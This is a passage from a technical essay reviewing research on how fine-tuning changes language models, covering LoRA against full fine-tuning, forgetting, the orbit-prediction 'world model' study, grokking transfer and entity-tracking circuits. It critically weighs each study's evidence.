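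By these estimates, RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT with 355 million weights, needed only 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, and 774 for a similar task with about a hundred times as much training data. The intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily as a smaller RoBERTa was pretrained, even though pretraining never used the tasks' labels. Larger models also tended to need fewer numbers. As with soft prompts, this suggests that models learn most of what they need for a task during pretraining.

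This doesn't show that 207 numbers can replace full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy on a two-way task, the target is 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%. Guessing gives 50%, so a model that reaches the target has made only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't imply a low-rank update. A random direction in the space of all weights usually makes a full-rank change to each matrix, so z can be short while every matrix's update has a high rank. Hu and colleagues treated low rank as a hypothesis inspired by the earlier work and didn't expect it to hold everywhere, giving the example of a task in a language that the model had not seen in pretraining.

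Hu and colleagues then examined what LoRA had learned in one of GPT-3's 96 layers. They measured how strongly the original matrix acted along the directions that a rank-4 update used. The result was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own strongest directions. The update had a size of 6.91, about 21.5 times the original 0.32. They concluded that LoRA amplifies features that the model had learned but hardly used. This would mean that adaptation redirects existing mechanisms, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a single layer, and the original signal is so weak that it's hard to distinguish amplifying a feature from adding one.

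### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The early tests were fairly easy ones. Biderman and colleagues chose harder material, programming and mathematics, and trained Llama 2 with 7 billion weights in two ways. In continued pretraining, the model read up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages. In instruction tuning, it went repeatedly through 73 million tokens of programming questions or 103 million tokens of mathematics questions, all with answers. They searched for a good learning rate (the size of each training step) for each method, applied LoRA to every type of matrix in the transformer's layers, and tried ranks of 16, 64 and 256. These are the best scores, in per cent:

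| Training | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Writing short programs | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | School word problems | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Instruction tuning on code | Writing short programs | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Instruction tuning on mathematics | School word problems | 63.4 | 64.2 |

Lower ranks did worse. In instruction tuning on code, rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7% after four passes through the data. Rank 64 came closer on mathematics, with 62.4%. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 256 trains 12.5% as many weights as the matrix contains, so it is not a very small update.

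Biderman and colleagues trained one model per setting, and the programming test has only 164 problems, so a difference of a few points on it could be partly luck. The gap in continued pretraining is more convincing because it appeared in both subjects and widened as the models were trained on more data.

Biderman and colleagues also computed the rank of the weight changes that full fine-tuning made during continued pretraining on code. Capturing 90% of the variation in those changes took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA typically uses. But random noise added to a weight matrix also has a high rank by this measure. The researchers acknowledge that full fine-tuning may have found a high-rank solution where a low-rank one would also have worked.

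In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) suggest that the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends on capacity. In their experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning unless the dataset was too large for the number of trained weights. That fits the table, where the gap appears with billions of tokens and mostly disappears with about a hundred million. LoRA also had to be applied to all the layers, especially those with the neurons, and needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. Very large batches reduced LoRA's performance more than they reduced full fine-tuning's.

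In reinforcement learning, they found that even rank 1 could match full fine-tuning. Supervised training supplies information with every token of a good answer. In the simplest kind of RL, the model writes a whole solution and learns only whether it was right, which is about one bit. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, that makes at most

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

whereas a rank-1 LoRA on a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights to store them in. This explains why capacity shouldn't be a limit, though it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good rank-1 solution. Later sections describe the direct editing of just 131,072 weights, and rank-1 adapters that cause misalignment.

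### Tuning and luck

Some reported differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning may come from how carefully researchers tuned each one. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* by training models to label prompts safe or unsafe. They used two models of about 400 million weights with matching pretraining data: an encoder, which reads text in both directions, and a decoder, which reads from left to right and can write. LoRA trained about 8 million weights. The researchers trained most versions 15 times with different random seeds. Before any run, they decided to count a difference as negligible if they could be confident it was less than 2 points.

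Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points on the encoder and about 2.7 on the decoder when both used learning rates from earlier work. Alderete and colleagues then searched for the best learning rate for each method on the encoder. Both did best at a quarter of the original rate, but the original rate had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. With the new rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, close enough to meet the study's standard for equivalence.

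LoRA's scores also varied across random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points at the original learning rate, about the same as the gap between the two methods. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, someone who trained once with each method would have seen LoRA win about one time in six. Tuning reduced the standard deviation to 0.65 points. The gaps that Biderman and colleagues found in continued pretraining are harder to attribute to poor tuning or seed variation, since they tuned both methods and some of the gaps were much larger.

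Having the decoder generate "safe" or "unsafe", rather than reading the label from a newly added classifier, changed the score little. Adding a one-sentence reason after the label in the training data raised LoRA's score from 78.7% to 82.7%, but raised full fine-tuning's only from 81.3% to 82.6%. The reason can't have influenced the label at test time, because the model generated the label first. A fixed sentence of the same length didn't help, and reasons taken from other prompts with the same label gave 60% of the benefit, so much of the gain seems to depend on the reason being specific to its prompt. LoRA's 4-point gain is probably somewhat inflated, because LoRA without reasons scored 1.7 points higher when Alderete and colleagues halved its learning rate.

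Researchers have proposed dozens of versions of LoRA meant to improve on it, but He and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 of them and found that well-tuned ordinary LoRA matched or beat most of the 20.

### Two solutions with the same score

Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning score the same, they can change the weights in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared them using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

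W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece maps one input direction, vᵢ, to one output direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The uᵢ are at right angles to each other, and so are the vᵢ. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest output directions of each fine-tuned matrix with all the output directions of the pretrained one. They called a fine-tuned direction an intruder dimension if it wasn't close to any of the pretrained matrix's directions.

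Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions and produced almost no new ones. LoRA produced many new directions at ranks up to 256 in Llama 2, but not at rank 2,048.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Hu and colleagues' suggestion that LoRA builds nothing new, because an intruder dimension may be an unfamiliar mixture of old directions. A direction spread evenly over 4,096 old ones has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 with each, where 1 would mean that they are identical. The result shows that LoRA reorganises a matrix's strongest directions, but we would have to study activations, not just compare weights, to learn whether the model uses those directions to compute something new.

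### What the model loses

The main drawback of adaptation is forgetting. A model trained on code may get worse at other tasks, and the people training it may not notice if they test it only on code.

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, on which guessing would average about 33%. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, Llama 2 averaged 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with rank-256 LoRA. After instruction tuning on code, it averaged 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA. Training on mathematics caused much less forgetting, and rank-256 LoRA caused almost as much as full fine-tuning there. The mathematical web pages caused the least, perhaps because their mostly ordinary English sentences resemble the pretraining data.

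A method that learns less tends to forget less, so a fair comparison needs models that have learned the same amount. In instruction tuning on code, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning's score and forgot less. In instruction tuning on mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared small RoBERTa models with equal accuracy on six classification tasks, and full fine-tuning forgot more in every case. But with some choices of α and learning rate, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at nearly the same task accuracy.

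Intruder dimensions are partly responsible for forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened these directions after training, the model got much better at predicting pretraining text and lost very little accuracy on its new task. Weakening other directions didn't have this effect. So at least some of the forgotten ability was still in the weights, and the update was interfering with it. Intruder dimensions can't explain all forgetting, though, since full fine-tuning causes more forgetting while producing almost none of them.

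Because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, removing the update restores the original model exactly. Houlsby and colleagues similarly noted that adapters can't damage performance on earlier tasks if each task has its own adapter. But the model can still forget while a LoRA update is active, and training one update on several tasks in sequence makes this worse. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA substantially reduced accuracy on the model's earlier tasks, and that a penalty for moving away from the original model recovered about 4 percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but also slowed or limited learning.

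### How fine-tuning can distort features

Adaptation can also hurt a model on the very task it is learning, if the test data differ from the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain this with a very simple model:

prediction = v · (Bx)

B turns an input x into features and comes from pretraining. The final layer v is new and starts at random. If y is the right answer and the loss is the squared error, one training step changes B by an amount proportional to

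(y − v · Bx) v xᵀ

This step changes the features of another input x′ in proportion to x · x′, the overlap between the two inputs. Inputs that resemble the training data therefore get new features, while inputs with no overlap keep their old ones. Meanwhile, v adjusts to the new features, so it no longer fits the features of shifted data.

The distortion is large at first because a random v makes large errors. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed training v alone until it works well, then training everything. They tested this on ten image datasets with shifted test data. On familiar data, full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than training only v, but it was 7 points less accurate on shifted data. The two-step method beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data.

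The argument assumes that the pretrained features are already good for the new task. They aren't always. Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, adapted DINOv3, an image model pretrained on 1.7 billion web images, to find man-made objects in sonar images of the seabed. The test images came from different places than the training images. On a scale where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing would score less than 0.01, they obtained these averages over three runs:

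| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| DINOv3, frozen, with a trained classifier | 0.300 |
| Small network trained from scratch | 0.563 |
| DINOv3 with LoRA, rank 4 (0.26% of weights) | 0.686 |
| DINOv3 with LoRA, rank 64 | 0.679 |
| DINOv3 with full fine-tuning | 0.698 |

Freezing the features was by far the worst choice here, even though the test data were shifted. LoRA and full fine-tuning scored too close together to distinguish with three runs. It's also unclear how much the large-scale pretraining helped, because a much smaller pretrained network scored 0.640, and its shortfall was within the noise.

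The argument about a random final layer applies less directly to language models that keep their pretrained output layer and write the answer as text. But these models can also do badly on shifted data. All the models that Alderete and colleagues trained, including those that wrote their answers, labelled 27–66% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts as unsafe. A general model with 8 billion weights, which they only prompted, mislabelled 2–3% of them. That model was about twenty times larger than the trained ones, so training on a narrow dataset may not have caused the difference.

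### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models and a robot-control model both ways. When performance on the new task was similar, the models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities.

They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original ones. The measure they used is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they separate. One version of it is

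KL = Σ p_new · log(p_new / p_old)

summed over the possible answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question has two acceptable answers, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The remaining 0.6 goes to wrong answers. RL trains on the model's own answers, so it can remove the wrong ones and keep the ratio between the right ones. The new probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL divergence is log 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If supervised training data always contain the second answer, the model moves towards giving it a probability of 1, where the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30. Both models are then always right, but the second has changed much more.

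Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL is biased towards solutions close to the original model in this way, while supervised training fits the model to its data, however far that moves it. In a small experiment with images of digits, they worked out which correct labels would move the model least. A model trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with RL. This suggests that RL protects against forgetting only by keeping the model close to the original, and that better-chosen training data could provide the same benefit.

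It is unclear why a shift on the new task should predict worse performance on unrelated ones. The relationship was also weaker in language models than in the small experiment, so other factors probably contribute. RL can only stay close to the original model if that model already produces a right answer sometimes. If it never does, RL has nothing to reward, and supervised examples may be the only way to start.

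## A model that predicted orbits without recovering the law of gravity

A pretrained model can predict the kind of data it was trained on almost perfectly and still be a poor starting point for a closely related task. Planetary orbits are a good test of this because physicists already know the law behind them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, and his law also applied to problems other than orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's law.

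The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned each system into a sequence of positions. The planets did not pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Half the sequences gave positions a week apart and half gave positions six months apart. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so their 109-million-weight model could learn to predict the next token, as a language model does.

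On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### From positions to forces

Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

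F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict this force for the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true answer at 1% of the positions. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. The masses then cancel, and the size of the force depends only on distance:

F / F_max = (r_min / r)²

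The model's predictions were poor. A simple method that averaged the two most similar labelled examples did well when the researchers gave it the true masses, relative positions and velocities. There were therefore enough labels for a learner that already had the right quantities, but this does not show that those quantities are easy to extract from positions.

In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the size of the force, without scaling, across about 10,000 solar systems. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the model could not have inferred the mass from the positions. The researchers therefore included two labelled forces from every test system in the training data. They then took five random samples of the model's predictions and ran a symbolic regression on each, using a program that searches many formulas for one that fits.

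| Source of the formula | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

With the simple method's predictions, the same program found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas are better evidence that it had no usable law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model. Three of the formulas ignore distance, and their values never vary by more than a factor of two, while the true force varies by a factor of thousands. The search probably found almost no pattern in the predictions and fitted whatever it could.

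### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a model might fail on it for incidental reasons, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit many. The probe compares this tendency with a world model, meaning a set of underlying states that determine the answers. In Othello, a board game where players place and flip tiles, the state is the current board, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

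The probe works as follows:

1. Assign each state a random answer, 0 or 1, so that inputs with the same state always get the same answer.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small sample of inputs, such as 100.
3. Record the copy's predictions on other inputs.
4. Repeat this with new random answers, 100 times in all.

No single prediction is right or wrong here, because a small sample doesn't settle the answer for states outside it. What matters is which inputs the copies treat alike. The probe gives two scores, based on

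R-IB: how often two inputs with the same state get the same prediction

D-IB: how often two inputs with different states get different predictions

and rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Both are necessary, since a model that always predicts 1 would do perfectly on the first and terribly on the second.

Orbits have continuous states, so the researchers used a variant in which the answers are linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model's extrapolations agreed poorly with those of a learner that received these quantities directly. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

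Vafa and colleagues also tested models that track a walker moving left and right along a line. The probe's scores were high when the line had two positions and fell as it grew to five, and the transformer did worse than four other kinds of network. In Othello, every network's top predicted move was legal more than 99% of the time, but the probe's scores were again well below 1. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When fine-tuned to output the board itself, they often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This makes sense, because pretraining rewarded them only for predicting moves.

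Vafa and colleagues also report that models with better probe scores transfer better to new tasks, but their own Othello figures make this doubtful. One of the new tasks was to judge which player had more tiles:

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.653 | 0.694 | 97.0% |
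| RNN, pretrained | 0.632 | 0.797 | 79.2% |

Mamba-2 and the RNN read a sequence one step at a time. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy by 20 percentage points without improving either probe score. Vafa and colleagues combine the scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB). By that measure the RNN was the best of the five pretrained networks, but it did worst on all three new tasks. They report correlations without signs, so readers can't tell from them whether higher scores went with better or worse transfer.

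One possible reason is that random answers treat all boards as unrelated. A network that represents the board well might sensibly give similar answers for boards that differ by one tile, which would lower its D-IB. Fine-tuning can also distort features learned in pretraining, so the probe may miss some of them. A low score is therefore some evidence against a particular world model, but it doesn't show that pretraining taught the network nothing useful.

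### Language models on the same task

Large language models might do better, because Newton's law appears many times in their training text. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of five planets, each with 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of those positions. The models had to predict the missing forces. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but called the forces "outcomes".

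A model that had recovered the law of gravity would need only one force label per planet to calculate the force at other positions, because the force times r² stays constant. In one system, the force was 0.0000291 when the planet was at (−26.06, −7.01), where r² is 728, so the product is 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is 657, so the force must be 0.0212 / 657 ≈ 0.0000323.

Most of the models' predictions were poor. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives the formulas that symbolic regression found: m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and 1 / (m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. These formulas are weak evidence because the force changed much less within most systems than between them, and with only five pairs of masses, a formula that leaves out distance can fit even good predictions fairly well. The direct comparison with the true forces is more convincing, but it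 covers five planets and models from 2025, so it is little evidence about current models.

### Whether the model had any reason to learn about force

The main objection to the orbit study is that predicting these orbits doesn't require Newton's law. The simulated planets followed exact ellipses, and a model can continue an ellipse without calculating a force. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), compares this with a person catching a ball, who predicts its path without solving equations of motion. Several world models can fit the same data equally well, and training on a single prediction task does little to favor Newton's. Training on more varied tasks might favor it, since Newton's law also covers chaotic motion, which ellipses can't describe.

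In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa replies that the study tested whether models had made the step from prediction to world model so far, not whether they could. That is fair, but it leaves open what the orbit model did learn. An ellipse, a position on it and an orbital period contain nearly the same information as a position, a velocity and the star's mass. A model that represented orbits by the first set of quantities could do badly on a probe built from linear functions of the second. So the poor score doesn't show whether the model had no coherent picture of orbits or just a different one.

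In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for that different picture and first found a problem with the tokens. Neighbouring bins start training with unrelated lists of numbers, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' released model, a linear probe on these lists recovered each coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. That makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues fixed this by giving a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had already tried this and got worse predictions, probably because small errors build up when a model predicts from its own outputs. Adding noise to the training inputs made the model robust to such errors, and it then predicted better than the version with tokens.

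Liu and colleagues also varied how many past positions the model could use. Newton's law needs only two, since for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

and acceleration is force divided by mass. They then used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse. These are approximate R² values:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
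|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The amount of context seems to determine whether the model's method is closer to Newton's or Kepler's. The Keplerian version also made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a model only to predict therefore tends to favor the Keplerian method.

But this doesn't settle whether a transformer can find Newton's law in the original data. Liu and colleagues used the same star in every simulation, whereas the stars in the original study had masses from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. When the star's mass is unknown, two positions are not enough to work out the acceleration. The probe result is also less surprising than it looks, because a model given only two positions has to calculate something close to the acceleration to predict the third. Liu and colleagues only suggest that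 the Newtonian version would transfer better. Fine-tuning both versions to predict forces around new stars would test this.

Vafa and colleagues also pretrained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both orbiting their common centre of mass. These orbits do reveal the masses, because the heavier body stays closer to the centre and the period depends on the total mass. The probe's result was still poor, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁ / e^r. Missing information about mass therefore can't be the whole explanation, although these orbits were still ellipses and the model still used binned coordinates.

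Another way to encourage a model to represent physics is to train it on physical quantities directly. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a similar transformer on 100,000 orbits. When they also trained it to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, its forecasts of position improved, even though they did not use that extra output. But better estimates of physical quantities did not always make long forecasts more reliable. Outside astronomy, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, also found that systems could perform well without modeling the dynamics accurately. They could earn high rewards on simple control tasks while predicting the effects of their actions badly.

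### The same algorithm with unequal transfer

The orbit model may have transferred badly because it predicted orbits by the wrong method. A study of much smaller networks shows that even the right method doesn't guarantee transfer. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 31, which works like a clock with 31 hours, so 20 + 15 gives 4. The networks learned to represent each number a as angles of the form

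2πka / 31

for a few whole numbers k, and to add the angles. A full turn changes nothing, so 35 and 4 have the same angle. This works for any pair of numbers, including the 40% of pairs that the researchers kept out of training.

Sager and colleagues produced two versions of this solution. Ordinary training gave a concentrated circuit, in which about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were nearly unused. For the other version, they rescaled the gradients during training so that every neuron in that layer received a learning signal of the same size. This gave a distributed circuit that used almost all the neurons. They then fine-tuned both on new operations and counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, until the networks were right on 90% of unseen pairs:

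| Starting point | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 1,410 | 1,200 |
| Concentrated addition circuit | 640 | 1,800 |
| Distributed addition circuit | 1,540 | 1,940 |

Subtraction can use the same angles as addition but has to combine them differently. The concentrated network learned subtraction in less than half the time an untrained network took, while the distributed network got no benefit from its training on addition. Multiplication doesn't use these angles, and both pretrained networks learned it more slowly than an untrained one.

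The concentrated network scored 99.8% on addition and the distributed one 97.6%, but this gap probably doesn't explain the difference in transfer. Sager and colleagues also started from a single trained network and spread out the circuit in one copy. That copy stayed above 98% on addition but took 1,052 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 608 for the other.

In the subtraction experiment, about two thirds of the concentrated network's lead over the distributed network came from its spare neurons, which addition hardly used. Removing them left its accuracy on addition unchanged but raised the time to learn subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs. So the network learned subtraction quickly partly by building new combinations of angles in these neurons and partly by reusing old ones. When the new task needed only a different final step, such as adding 7 to the answer, both networks learned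 it at least twice as fast as an untrained one, and neither had a consistent advantage.

These results also limit what we can infer from the orbit model's failure. Vafa and colleagues expect a model that has learned the true world model to adapt easily to new tasks that depend on it. But the distributed network had a correct, general method for addition and learned subtraction no faster than a network that had learned nothing. The inductive bias probe measures how a model extrapolates rather than how fast it learns, but both depend on how easily fine-tuning can use what the model already computes. Poor adaptation can therefore mean that the right mechanism is missing or that fine-tuning can't easily use it.

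## What fine-tuning changed in an entity-tracking circuit

When fine-tuning improves a model, the gain could come from a new mechanism or from better use of an old one. To tell these apart, researchers have to find the mechanism before and after training and compare the two. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, did this for entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which thing in a text has which property. A shortened version of their task looks like this:

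"The key is in Box M, the lamp is in Box T, the coin is in Box R. Box T contains the"

The right answer is "lamp". The real prompts had seven boxes, so a random guess among the objects would be right 14% of the time. Each object comes before its box in the list but after it in the question. This change in order stops an induction head from solving the task by finding an earlier "Box T contains the" and copying the next word.

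The researchers compared LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, Goat on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat on the same arithmetic without LoRA. LLaMA-7B answered 66% of the box questions correctly and Vicuna 67%, while Goat and FLoat both reached 82%, even though their fine-tuning data contained only arithmetic.

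### The heads that find what is in a box

Prakash and colleagues located the heads that Llama uses with path patching. This is a narrower form of activation patching that replaces a component's output only where it enters one other component, so it tests a single connection. They scored each connection by

(p_patched − p_original) / p_original

where p is the probability of the right object. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, for instance, the score is −0.75. They worked backwards from the answer, first finding the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that feed into those, and so on. After they discarded heads that contributed less than 1% to performance, 72 heads in four groups remained. (A head counts again if it works at a second position.) In the example, information passes through them in this order:

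1. At the first "T", in the list, 5 structure readers collect information about the surrounding phrase.
2. At the second "T", in the question, 20 position detectors pick up this information and represent where in the list the object is.
3. At the last word, "the", 7 position transmitters copy the location from the second "T".
4. Also at "the", 40 value fetchers use the location to attend to "lamp" and raise its logit.

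The middle heads carry a location rather than the object or the letter on the box. To test this, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on one list with a question about its third object. They then moved the outputs of the middle heads into a run on a different list, where the question was about the first object. The model tended to name the third object of the second list. If the heads had carried the object, it would have named something from the first list. This held for 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because none of these tests affected them much.

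To see whether the fine-tuned models use the same circuit, the researchers kept only Llama's 72 heads in each model. They replaced the output of every other head with its average and left all the neurons in place. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Nothing | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna | Conversations | 67 | 65 |
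| Goat | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. In Goat and FLoat, the old circuit alone scored higher than the full Llama model but about 10 points lower than the full fine-tuned models.

A new search in Goat and FLoat found 175 heads in each, in the same four groups. Goat's circuit included 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's. Prakash and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit, but the difference in size is weak evidence for that because they started with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for each of the other two models. They had to choose these numbers themselves because path patching has no natural cut-off.

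When Prakash and colleagues kept only the Llama heads that correspond to Goat's 175, and left their weights unchanged, Llama's accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. That closed 11 points of its 16-point gap with Goat. They suspect that some of the heads they removed work against the right answer. If so, much of what Goat gained was already available in the base model.

### Patching between two models

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary patching uses one model and two prompts, whereas this method uses one prompt and two models:

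1. Run Goat on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of Llama finish the computation and check its answer.
4. Repeat this over many prompts, and then for each of the other groups.

Patching in Goat's value fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level, and patching in the position transmitters also raised it substantially. FLoat gave similar results. If fine-tuning had changed how the heads encode information, the patching would have failed because Llama's later layers would have been unable to use Goat's activations.

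The groups of heads also had the same roles in all four models, but the value fetchers in the fine-tuned models were better at retrieving the right object. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning kept the mechanism and improved how it handles information about position.

The evidence that the mechanism stayed the same is fairly strong, but the result for the value fetchers is weaker evidence about position than it seems. They are the last step, so their output already contains the chosen object. Copying that output into Llama also transfers the effects of every improvement at Goat's earlier steps. The position transmitters are better evidence because they carry a location that Llama's own value fetchers still have to use. Patching in the other direction, from Llama into Goat, would help show which improvements Goat's higher accuracy depends on.

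### Wrappers around an old ability

Nobody knows the full mechanism behind any behaviour of a model as large as Llama, so a circuit study can always miss part of it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by using small networks whose abilities they could control. They built some with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

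In their main experiment, the researchers pretrained a network to count a given letter in a string, and in one version that letter was almost always "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a. The network could fit these data by learning to count b's or by continuing to count a's and adding 1. On a string with four a's and two b's, this shortcut gives 5 instead of the correct 2.

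Networks that had hardly practised counting b's in pretraining took the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small, localised change on top of an old ability that is still there. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned network computes

g(f(x)) = (number of a's in x) + 1

If this is right, removing the wrapper should bring the old ability back. The researchers searched for the neurons whose removal most improved how well the network counted a's. In networks fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing 5–15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. Linear probes could also still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned network's activations in most cases. But a probe can find information that a network doesn't use, as Ravichander and colleagues showed, so the pruning test is more convincing.

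Jain and colleagues also measured how quickly the ability returned when they retrained the network on its old task. If pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting b's, the network could count a's again after 100–1,000 steps. In the shortcut case, it took about 3,000. A comparison network, pretrained to count b's and then trained to count a's, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The suppressed ability returned in fewer steps than the comparison network needed, but in the shortcut case only about a third fewer.

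They found a similar pattern in small language models that write simple stories. They pretrained these models to include features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%. After 30 steps of retraining, the share rose to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after the same number of steps. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories. However, the first model's training loss also fell much faster than the control's, which supports the finding that it relearned twists more quickly.

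Wrappers probably depend on fine-tuning with a low learning rate and on an existing ability that offers a shortcut. Jain and colleagues used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining. When they used the higher rate and removed the shortcut from the data, the Tracr network's attention pattern changed.

### Tasks that the base model did badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies found little change because they chose tasks the base model could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of mathematical problem, such as continuing number sequences and finding least common multiples. The base model solved 16–40% of these problems, and LoRA raised this to about 80–99%.

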